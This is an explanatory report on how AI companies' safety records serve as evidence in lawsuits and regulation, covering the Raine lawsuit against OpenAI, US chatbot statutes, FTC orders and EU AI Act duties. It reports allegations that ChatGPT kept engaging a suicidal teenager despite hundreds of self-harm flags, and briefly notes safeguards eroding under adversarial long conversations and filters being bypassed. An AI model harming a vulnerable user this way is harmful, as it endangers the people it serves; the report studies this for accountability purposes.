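# Documented safety architecture as evidence in legal and regulatory review of AI systems

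## What is a documented safety architecture, and why does it matter in law?

A safety architecture is the set of safeguards around an AI system and how they depend on one another. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure for preventing, detecting or limiting harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, checking users' ages at sign-up, or having staff read alarming conversations. The architecture is documented if the company keeps safety records, meaning documents and logs that show which safeguards it planned, tested, approved, ran and changed. Engineers need these records to maintain the system, and regulators and courts need them to work out, often years later, whether the company took enough care. By then the company may have updated or withdrawn the model, so the records can be most of the available evidence.

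A content filter, which blocks or changes individual inputs or outputs judged harmful, is one part of a safety architecture. It cannot prevent some dangers, and a lawsuit over a chatbot shows why.

### A danger that builds over weeks

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, used OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT from September 2024 until he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued the company that August. The next paragraph describes allegations from their *First Amended Complaint*, and OpenAI disputes them.

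The Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image in their son's conversations for self-harm content in real time. They say it flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The last photograph their son uploaded, on the day he died, scored 0 percent, although months of earlier messages made its meaning plain. They say the system never stopped a conversation.

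A filter compares each score with a threshold. At a threshold of 90 percent, it would have acted on 23 of the 377 messages, about 6 percent. At 50 percent, it would have acted on roughly half, and presumably on many harmless messages from other people too. No usable threshold catches the photograph. The weekly count, however, rose roughly seven- to tenfold in four months. That rise isn't visible in any single score, so a person or program has to keep count to detect it.

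Research on long conversations supports the same conclusion. *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of delusion-related language, describes how individually harmless replies can form a pattern of reinforcement. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) covers 6,237 chatbot replies from 705 conversations and finds that warning signs cluster in neighbouring replies. It treats a single detection as insufficient evidence of psychological harm and looks at repetition instead. A model's internal safeguards can also weaken under deliberate pressure. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found that good behaviour in a first reply did not reliably predict good behaviour late in a long exchange.

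OpenAI accepts the general point about context. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request can look ordinary alone but alarming beside earlier messages, including messages from a separate chat. However, OpenAI does not accept the Raines' conclusion. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that ChatGPT had directed their son to seek help more than 100 times, that he had reported risk factors going back years before he used it, and that it did not cause his death.

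### The layers

Engineers use "defence in depth" to mean layering imperfect safeguards so that if one fails, another may still work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to training, deployment and later monitoring. For a chatbot, the layers are roughly as follows.

Developers first use human ratings and worked examples to train the model to refuse some requests and handle others with care. They may also remove dangerous material from the training data. They then add input and output filters, usually small programs that score the user's message before the model answers, or the answer before the user sees it. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) compares six large AI companies and reports that all of them have at least message-by-message filters like these.

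Age and access controls govern who may use the system and in what form. They are weak wherever a child can type in a false birth date. The Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded their son's age. If it had, one part of the product held information that other parts needed. Limits on tools and permissions matter more once a chatbot can send emails, make purchases or run code. Some developers require the user to confirm an agent's plan before the agent acts.

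Monitoring over time is the layer that could catch a rising weekly count. Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish between single messages, conversations, series of sessions, accounts and outside signals. OpenAI's version includes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that the company keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. Human escalation then refers a case to a person. In early 2026 Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to human support, though some sent imminent threats to internal reviewers.

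Shutdown can mean ending one conversation or withdrawing a whole model. Ending a conversation is not always the safe choice, and Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a person in crisis may itself do harm. Incident response is what the company does after something goes wrong. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that during limited, monitored use of an internal model, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's tests had missed. They paused access, wrote new tests based on what they had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under continued monitoring.

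Finally, each layer needs a person who is responsible for it. An alarm threshold that any engineer may adjust is a different safeguard from one that only a named manager may change.

How much the layers lean on one another is easiest to see in a small working system. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, built one at the company Sword Health to sit outside an existing chatbot:

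1. A light classifier reads each new message together with the earlier conversation and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others.
2. A reasoning model rechecks whatever the classifier flags, to weed out metaphors and accounts of past events.
3. If the recheck confirms a risk, the software gives the chatbot a clinical protocol to follow in its reply.

The team tested this on simulated conversations and had five psychologists judge the results. With the protocol, the estimated chance of a proper response rose from 62.9 to 88.5 percent for one chatbot model and from 28.3 to 87.5 percent for another. But the protocol only helps if the detection steps flag the conversation, and they missed about 8 percent of the risky ones. In about another fifth of the risky conversations, they flagged the risk two or more turns after the point at which the psychologists saw it. Even a careful description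 of the protocol alone would omit these results.

### The records

Companies name their files differently, but most safety records belong to one of seven kinds.

| Safety record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Design decision | What did the company choose, what did it reject, and why? |
| Risk assessment | Which harms did it foresee, and how likely and serious did it think they were? |
| Test report | How did a given version perform, and under what test? |
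| Release approval | Who judged the system ready, on what evidence, and over whose objections? |
| Change log | What changed, when, and on whose authority? |
| Operating log | What did the system do for a particular user at a particular moment? |
| Incident report | What went wrong, when did the company find out, and what did it do next? |

Much of the value of these records comes from comparing them. The Raines allege that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to continue them, and that in February 2025 it removed the subject from its list of disallowed content. A change log would confirm or refute those dates, and comparing it with the operating log would show what happened afterwards. The family says that their son's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. That sequence fits their theory, but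 a boy whose condition was worsening might have written more under either rule.

Test reports need similar care, because a score is hard to interpret without knowing how the test was run. The Raines point to a document that OpenAI published with a later model, GPT-5. On their reading, it shows that GPT-4o, the model their son used, scored 100 percent on one self-harm category in single-question tests and 73.5 percent in conversations of several turns. Both figures can be accurate, but someone who saw only the first would misjudge how the product behaved in ordinary use.

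### Planned, running, working

Suppose a company has a rule that five self-harm flags in one week send an account to a human reviewer. A signed design document proves that somebody planned the rule, but not that engineers ever switched it on. To prove that, the company needs the operating log, with an entry showing that the alert for this account went off at 2:14 a.m. and that a reviewer opened it at 2:31. Showing that the safeguard worked is harder, because the reviewer may have read the conversation and done nothing useful. The company would need a comparison with similar cases that lacked the safeguard, or at least a test realistic enough to stand in for one.

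Both sides in the Raine case rely on evidence that safeguards were running. The 377 flags, if genuine, show that detection was running, and the more than 100 times ChatGPT reportedly pointed the boy to help would show that a safeguard in its replies was running too. Neither number measures what difference the safeguards made. On the family's account, detection did not lead to adequate action. That would be a gap, meaning a foreseeable harm for which no working safeguard exists or for which nobody can show that one works.

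When a log was created also matters. The Raines say that the moderation scores were generated at the time of the conversations. If someone had run the old messages through the same software after the death, the scores might be identical, but they would be evidence only of what OpenAI could have known.

Evidence that safeguards work is scarce. Bengio and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 organisations in which few systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. Published test results often omit information that an outsider would need to assess them. OpenAI reports that its 2026 changes improved safe responses by 50 percent in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but gives no starting rate, so the rate could have risen from 40 to 60 percent or from 60 to 90 percent. Some developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments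 that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This at least requires them to connect the evidence to the claim.

### The legal ideas

Five legal ideas recur wherever people argue over these records.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that harm of this general type was foreseeable, and that the breach caused the injury. *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026), a litigator's overview, explains that risk assessments and monitoring practices bear on what was foreseeable, while version histories and audit trails bear on cause. The United States has no single federal standard of reasonable care for AI, so a court may also look at the company's own policies. Och warns that ambitious language about best practice can become the standard the company then fails to meet.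 Following common industry practice does not guarantee a defence either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Many tugs had none, but the court found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost for lack of one.

A design defect is a flaw in a product's design that makes it legally unsafe. A design defect claim is about the product more than the company's conduct, and under strict liability the injured person need not prove carelessness. The Raines' original complaint, as quoted by the trade site PPC Land, alleges that GPT-4o "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect". The record of design decisions matters to such a claim because it may show that the company considered a safer alternative.

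Failure to warn means that the company knew, or should have known, of a danger and did not tell users, so dates matter a great deal. In August 2025 OpenAI said publicly that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The Raines claim that the company had known this for some time and concealed it. An earlier internal test or incident report showing the problem would help them, while a run of clean reports up to that summer would help OpenAI.

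Regulatory compliance, which is separate from all three, means doing what a statute or regulator requires. A company can fail to comply without hurting anyone. It can also face a negligence claim despite obeying every rule, although Och notes that it may offer its compliance as evidence of reasonable care.

The burden of proof determines who must convince the court, and how strongly. In an American civil suit, the person suing must normally show that the claim is more likely true than not, so missing records tend to hurt that person first, unless a rule of law shifts the burden. But if a law requires a company to keep a file, the company must produce it, and not having it can itself be a violation.

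### Who reads the records

In a regulator's routine review, which can happen without an accident or accusation, officials compare a file with a list of requirements. Aviation has long worked this way. Kierans and colleagues describe a software standard, DO-178C, that requires documents traceable through the whole life of the software, and American and European authorities can audit these documents. EU product law similarly relies on technical documentation (a file on design, testing and risk controls) that the authorities may inspect. The single-question test with its score of 100 percent might pass such a review without comment if the rules required only that the developer test for self-harm content.

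An investigation starts with a suspicion, perhaps after a complaint or a reported incident. Officials choose their own questions, and the law may let them compel answers. They would want to know why nobody had tested longer conversations and whether anyone on the staff had suggested it.

In a lawsuit, the parties dispute one set of events before a judge or jury. Each side must hand over relevant documents in discovery, and each picks out what helps its case. The question narrows to whether a better test would have exposed the danger to the particular user, on the version they used, before the harm occurred. Governments can also sue. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Private claims have multiplied too, and in February 2026 a San Francisco court agreed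 to coordinate twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Families were still pressing their claims there at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

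## What do regulators and lawyers expect makers of consumer chatbots to document?

In the United States, expectations about the safety records a chatbot company should keep come mainly from state statutes, a set of federal orders for information and a letter from state attorneys general. These sources differ greatly in legal force, and no single rule lists the records a company must keep.

### What binds a company in December 2026

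California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) says this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a system can do rather than how the company markets it.

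Under California's SB 243, a company must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and it "shall publish details on the protocol required by this subdivision" on its website. A company without a protocol may not let its chatbot talk to users. From 1 July 2027, companies must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

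The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), or HB 2225, will take effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have to disclose "the details of the protocols required by this section" on their websites and in their apps, along with a yearly count of crisis referrals. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) explains that violations will fall under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which can mean triple damages.

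A second California statute, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July. Its final text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), is much more specific about records. Companies that admit children must document a risk assessment before they release a new or substantially changed chatbot. The larger ones must also pay for independent audits, the first generally by January 2029, and keep the documents the auditor needs while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterwards. Until 2032, companies with yearly revenue under $500 million are exempt from the audits.

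In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent the federal orders to seven companies that run companion chatbots, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). The FTC said it wanted to learn what steps, "if any", the companies had taken to evaluate the safety of their chatbots as companions. Its *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) has 23 requests, mostly covering the period since January 2022. Each company had 45 days to reply, and an official had to swear to the answers. The orders are for a study, unlike the subpoenas the agency issued in 2026. They set no permanent rule on which records to keep, but they are still the most detailed public list of what an American regulator wants to see.

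In a letter dated 9 December 2025, state and territorial Attorneys General (2025) asked 13 AI companies to commit to 16 demands by 16 January 2026. There were 42 Attorneys General, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). A letter cannot create a legal duty, but they warned that inadequate safeguards "may violate our respective laws", meaning existing laws.

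In its order, the FTC repeatedly asks which protective measures the company considered or tested for each product, whether it adopted them, and if not, why not. The FTC also asks for the job title of whoever approved each version for release. A company that recorded only the safeguards it adopted could not answer fully.

### Age assurance

Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. The FTC asks for every technique the company has used or considered, its reasons for rejecting any of them, and all related tests and audits. It also asks what the company does when a user's messages suggest that the user is a child. If a chatbot's memory already holds a child's age, as the Raines allege, the relevant record would be any rule for applying stricter protections based on that information.

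SB 243's extra duties towards minors apply only when a company "knows" that a user is a minor, and the law does not require companies to find out users' ages. A company that collects little information about age therefore has fewer duties. HB 2225 narrows this loophole a little by also covering chatbots directed at minors.

Adam's Law requires a company either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, Eichen and Leong expect most companies to rely on an age signal from the phone's operating system, which places the user in one of four age brackets. A developer that receives the signal counts as knowing the user's age range, so a log of those signals could become important evidence. Many people who use a chatbot through a web browser will have no such signal, and the state's proposed regulations would not accept a self-declared age for them.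 From July 2027, every covered company must publish a description of its method, even if it admits no children.

### Detecting self-harm and violent intent

HB 2225 requires companies to use "reasonable methods" to identify expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including eating disorders, and to publish the safeguards they use. California's SB 243 will require annual reports describing protocols to "detect, remove, and respond to instances of suicidal ideation". Companies must also use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal ideation, a phrase the statute doesn't define. New York's companion chatbot law requires a similar protocol, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

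Neither SB 243 nor HB 2225 requires a company to publish error rates. A company could therefore comply with the publication duty by accurately describing its detection software, even if the software missed a third of the cases it was meant to detect.

The FTC asks for more detail, including whether the company finds harm through automated review, human review or complaints. For minors, it asks for internal usage data, including any "behavioral signals that trigger review or intervention". It also wants an entry for each user message that broke a rule and each chatbot reply that the company linked to harm. Each entry should give the date, the user's age group, the problem, any sanction and what the company did about it. In a case like the Raines', that could mean an entry for every flagged message, if the company's rules treated those messages as violations.

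Violent intent gets much less attention. The protocol duties in SB 243 and HB 2225 cover self-harm only. The closest demand comes from the Attorneys General, who want each company to publish a protocol on "whether and when" it will report threats of violence, self-harm and illegal drug use to mental health professionals, the police or parents. Because of the word "whether", a company could satisfy the demand by publishing a decision never to report. Adam's Law will require reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to hurt others, but this covers the chatbot's replies, not a plan the child already has.

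### Crisis referral

SB 243 requires the protocol to include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line. The annual report must state how many of these notifications the company issued in the preceding calendar year, and the Office of Suicide Prevention will post the data online. HB 2225 requires companies to publish almost the same number themselves. Since both duties begin in 2027, the first figure in each state should cover 2026, and a company that has not been counting may find it hard to reconstruct.

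The number is also hard to interpret. If a company reports 40,000 referrals one year and 80,000 the next, its users may be in more distress, its detection may have improved, it may have twice as many users, or a new version of the software may be flagging harmless text such as song lyrics. The count also leaves out every conversation the software missed. To interpret it, a reader would need the number of users, the version of the detector and an estimate of missed cases. Companies cannot add these to the California report, because SB 243 limits it to the listed items.

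Adam's Law adds a duty to keep the underlying conversations. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. It must keep the relevant records in usable form for at least three years if it has given that notice or knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

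### Reminders that the user is talking to a machine

SB 243 requires a notice whenever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human. It also requires a reminder to known minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. HB 2225 requires a notice at the start and every three hours, or every hour for minors.

Suppose a 15-year-old, whose age the company knows, chats without stopping from 8:00 to 11:30 p.m. SB 243 requires one break reminder, by 11:00. HB 2225 would require four notices, at 8:00, 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00. Neither statute specifies whether a twenty-minute pause would restart the timing, so each company has to choose a rule. The FTC asks companies how they define a chat session, and a written definition would help a company answer that question and decide how to treat pauses.

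Neither statute expressly requires a company to log its reminders, but a company without a log would struggle to show that the reminders appeared. The FTC also asks where, when and how prominently companies disclose their products' features, limits and risks. The Attorneys General want a permanent warning about harmful outputs on the screen where people type.

Judging by the text of the laws, California may have no statute requiring break reminders for children in the first half of 2027. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, apparently from 1 January, but its own reminder requirement for children does not start until July.

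### Long sessions and dependency

The FTC asks for monthly figures, by age group, on how often and how long people chat. It wants the median, 75th percentile and 95th percentile. The high percentiles matter because the median session can be ten minutes even when one session in twenty lasts more than four hours. The FTC also asks for any plans to make sessions longer or more frequent, including presentations to investors. An investigator could compare those plans with the company's safety assessments from the same months.

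None of these texts would directly require a company to notice a rise in flagged messages like the one alleged in the Raine case. The FTC does ask how companies measure and categorise user behaviour, including the number, length and timing of conversations, and the answers would at least show whether a company was tracking that behaviour.

HB 2225 addresses dependency by requiring companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, such as praising them excessively, simulating loneliness when they want to leave, or discouraging breaks. The statute does not specify what records would prove that a company took these measures. To change incentives inside companies, the Attorneys General want them to separate revenue decisions from safety decisions and to tie staff performance measures to safety.

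These statutes impose no time limits yet. From July 2027, Adam's Law will by default limit children to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations will also be off by default. Adults have no comparable limits.

### Repeat accounts after a ban

None of these texts mentions people who open a new account after a ban. The closest request is in the FTC order, where the agency asks companies how they enforce their rules and what sanction followed each violation. A company's answer might show that it banned an account on 3 May without showing that the same person opened a new one the next day.

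To detect the return, the company would have to match accounts by email address, device or payment details. The FTC treats such details as personal information and asks separately how companies collect, store and share them. A company that matches accounts would therefore have to answer questions about privacy as well as safety.

Adam's Law will prohibit a company from deleting a child's account while the account is associated with conversations that the company has to preserve. The company could presumably still block access, but its records would need to distinguish blocked accounts from deleted ones.

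### Parental controls

Neither SB 243 nor HB 2225 requires parental controls. The FTC asks companies about any controls they have considered or built, including whether each setting was on by default and how many people in each age group opted in. Uptake matters because even a well-designed control does little good if few families turn it on.

Adam's Law will require defaults, including the time limits, that only a parent can change. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place. By January 2028, and every two years after that, companies must also test whether samples of children and parents can find and use the safety features, and must document their design decisions. This goes further than a duty to publish a policy because it requires evidence of how people use the product.

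### Human review

The FTC asks who monitors for harm, including their job titles, expertise and credentials. It wants monthly counts of complaints about the chatbot's replies, and how many of them the company escalated, investigated or resolved. It also asks for all documents about safety concerns that employees or contractors raised, and for the company's analysis of them.

The Attorneys General want companies to make named executives responsible for safety and to publish a timeline for responding to incidents, and they suggest 24 hours for high-risk outputs. Log entries with the times of each alert and its review would show whether a company met such a target, which monthly totals would not.

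Neither SB 243 nor HB 2225 requires a person to review conversations. HB 2225 allows "automated or human-mediated responses", so a fully automated system could comply. Companies that use human reviewers should still expect questions about them.

### What law firms tell clients to keep

The law firm Baker McKenzie advises chatbot companies to assess and strengthen their systems now and to document their "controls and decision-making", before a lawsuit or regulator forces them to. This is professional advice, not law. It is broad, but the FTC order shows what it could mean in practice.

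A useful record of a test would identify the version tested, the date, the harms tested, the pass mark and the person who approved the release. For a design choice, it would list the alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them, preferably in a note written at the time of the decision. The FTC defines "document" to include drafts, chat messages and work-related material on employees' own devices, so the agency could review an engineer's objection in a chat alongside the official memo.

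A written policy doesn't prove that staff follow it. Baker McKenzie describes SB 243 as requiring companies to "maintain, publish, and operationalize" their protocols. The statute uses only the first two verbs, while HB 2225 adds "implements". The firm's reading is safer for a client, because a published protocol that nobody follows could mislead consumers. If the policy promises human review within an hour, for example, the company would need log entries to prove that reviews met the deadline. Och's warning about ambitious language applies here, because the same logs would also show every review that missed it.

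Mondaq's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* advises companies to start building systems to collect and report data on crisis referrals. Morgan Lewis warns companies not to assume that complying with California's law means complying with Washington's and Oregon's. A company may therefore need to record which state's rules it applied to each user. A few products require extra paperwork. In Utah, for example, suppliers of mental health chatbots must file detailed governance policies.

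Law firms earn fees from this kind of work and have reason to be cautious. Their advice is best read as a forecast of what regulators and courts will ask for.

| Safeguard | Expected record | Source of the expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Age assurance | Methods used and rejected, reasons, tests | FTC order |
| | Public description of the method | Adam's Law, from July 2027 |
| Detection of self-harm | Published protocol | SB 243, in force; HB 2225, from January 2027 |
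| Detection of violent intent | Published policy on reporting threats | Attorneys General letter |
| Crisis referral | Yearly count of referrals | HB 2225, from January 2027; SB 243, from July 2027 |
| Machine reminders | Wording, placement and timing of disclosures | FTC order |
| Long sessions and dependency | Session lengths by age group; plans to increase use | FTC order |
| Repeat accounts after a ban | No express demand; sanctions for each violation come closest | FTC order |
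| Parental controls | Default settings and uptake | FTC order |
| | Usability tests and design decisions | Adam's Law, by January 2028 |
| Human review | Reviewers' roles and credentials; complaints escalated | FTC order |
| All safeguards | Risk assessments, controls and reasons for decisions | Professional advice, such as Baker McKenzie's |

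## What must developers of frontier models and high-risk systems keep on file?

Besides the laws on consumer chatbots, other laws cover the underlying AI models, or AI that affects decisions about people's jobs, loans or medical care. The most detailed is the European Union's AI Act, which has separate record-keeping rules for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and for "high-risk" systems. That legal category includes software for ranking job applicants and some AI in medical devices. California and New York have shorter laws on frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time.

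One company can fall under both EU regimes. A model developer that also sells a recruitment tool needs one file for the model and another for the tool. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't high-risk, so its developer's main EU file will cover the model.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The stricter rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk.

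Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four duties for developers of these models. They must evaluate the model, including by running and documenting adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These duties began on 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to demand files, followed a year later, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

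Article 55 doesn't specify what the files should look like or how long to keep them. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out those details in the Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying with Article 55. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

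Signing the Code doesn't prove compliance either, since its objectives state that even following it is not conclusive evidence. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, adds that such codes do not create a "presumption of conformity", meaning the law doesn't assume that a company following the Code has complied.

The chapter lists four risks that every signatory must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. Public mental health appears only among examples of other risks to consider. A developer's model file could therefore be complete but contain little about the kind of danger the Raines allege.

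### The framework

The first document is a Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company manages systemic risk across its models. It must define measurable risk tiers, usually based on what a model can do, and describe the safeguards each tier requires. It must also state who is responsible for what, which events trigger extra tests, and whether governments or other outsiders influence release decisions.

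The company must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far, and state its assumptions. If a company forecasts in March that its models will reach a dangerous level of hacking skill by December, it will struggle to claim later that it was surprised when they did.

The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. It must review the framework at least once a year, and the review must list any times the company failed to follow the framework, with the reasons. Under Samwald et al., the company must send the AI Office every update to the framework, but is not expressly required to send the review itself.

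### The model report and its justification

The second document, the Safety and Security Model Report, covers a particular model. The company must normally give it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith, the full report can be up to 15 business days late, but the company must still promptly send its reasons for releasing the model.

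In the core of the report, the developer must justify in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable, and state the safety margin it allowed for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that people bypass. It must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. For example, a developer might argue that its model is safe to release because a filter stops nearly all requests for help with cyberattacks. The report might state that this argument fails if users find a reliable way around the filter. If they do, the developer must update the report.

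The developer must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out everything the model can do. Officials can then see how much the argument depends on the safeguards. The report must also describe the safeguards' limitations, include all relevant test results, and explain how the developer ran and scored each test. That explanation would expose a gap like the one the Raines allege between single-question tests and longer conversations.

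For each relevant test, the developer must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs. Five samples let officials see what the test was like, but they are too few to estimate reliably how often a safeguard fails. If it fails in 5 percent of cases, there is about a 77 percent chance (0.95^5) that five random samples will contain no failures. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

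For its most capable models, a company must usually update the report every six months. If a deliberate change to a model undermines the justification, the company must finish the update before releasing the change. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation. Smaller companies may give less detail.

### Outside evaluators

Developers must also have qualified outsiders test the model for systemic risks. Samwald and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one that does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management. Developers must give the evaluator enough access, information and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. Where appropriate, access includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

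A developer can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when the new model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. In both cases, the developer must explain in the model report why no outside evaluators took part. If they did take part, the developer must attach any available reports from them, subject to confidentiality, and the evaluators keep control over publication.

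### Incident reports

The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

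The time limit runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the event. The duty also applies when the company suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". The Code requires the company to check sources such as police reports, news reports and social media, not just wait for complaints.

Suppose a company learns on 1 March that its model may have contributed to a user's death. By 11 March it must report the dates, the harm, the known chain of events, the model involved, the available material on the model's role, and the company's response so far. The analysis of causes, including the user's inputs, the model's outputs and any safeguards that failed, can come later. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after resolving it.

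These duties are broader than the four listed systemic risks, since they cover a single death and serious harm to one person's mental health. The drafters state that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. They warn that companies cannot wait until after an incident to gather the evidence, because by then it may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented".

### How long developers must keep the model file

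The Code's ten-year retention rule follows a list of four descriptions: the model's architecture, how the model fits into wider AI systems, the tests and their results, and the safeguards. The period starts when the model goes on the market. Summaries of the Code are less precise. For example, artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a minimum of ten years for "detailed records of safety and risk management activities".

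The next paragraph of the Code requires companies to keep track of their "processes, measures, and key decisions" and their reasons for choosing particular methods. It doesn't say how long they must keep this material. The order of the text suggests that the ten-year period doesn't apply, though one could argue that it should. The AI Office will have the model report, which includes an account of the release decision, but the Code may not require the company to keep the meeting notes behind that decision for as long.

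Companies must keep incident records for a separate minimum of five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later. For a model released in September 2026, the ten-year period ends in September 2036. If the model contributes to an incident in 2034, the company must keep the incident records until at least 2039. After September 2036, it could still have its analysis of the incident but not the original test results.

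The European Commission's *Article 53* also requires developers of less capable general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, which authorities can request. Developers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Most open-source models are exempt from both duties, unless they pose systemic risk. The Code's Transparency chapter sets a ten-year retention period for the technical documentation.

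### When the rules for high-risk systems begin

No company has to have a high-risk file yet. The Parliament approved a postponement on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The main requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems on the Act's list, such as tools for recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council explain that technical standards and national authorities were not ready for the original general date of 2 August 2026.

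The rules apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only if the company later makes significant changes to its design. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without the new file. The company would still be wise to keep a record of the original design, since it might have to show that the design hadn't changed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

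One new rule makes safeguards legally important sooner. From 2 December 2026, the amended Act prohibits companies from supplying AI systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies if the system is meant for that purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the preamble, adequate safeguards must "demonstrably" prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely. The ban doesn't prescribe a particular file, but a company accused of breaking it would want dated tests of its safeguards.

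### What goes into a high-risk file

From those dates, developers must draw up technical documentation before they put a system on the market, and keep it up to date, under European Commission's *Article 11*. The minimum contents are in European Commission's *Annex IV*. Take a tool that ranks job applicants. Its developer would have to describe:

- the tool's purpose, version, design and training data
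- the main design choices, with the reasons, assumptions and trade-offs behind them
- its accuracy, including its accuracy for specific groups of people
- foreseeable unintended outcomes, such as discrimination
- the risk management process and the human oversight the tool needs
- later changes, and the plan for monitoring the tool in use

The file must also contain test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The date and signature show who took responsibility for a result and when, which is often hard to establish years later. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form.

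According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*, Article 9 requires a continuous process for finding, documenting and reducing risks. The developer must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For the recruitment tool, foreseeable misuse could include a busy manager treating the ranking as a final decision.

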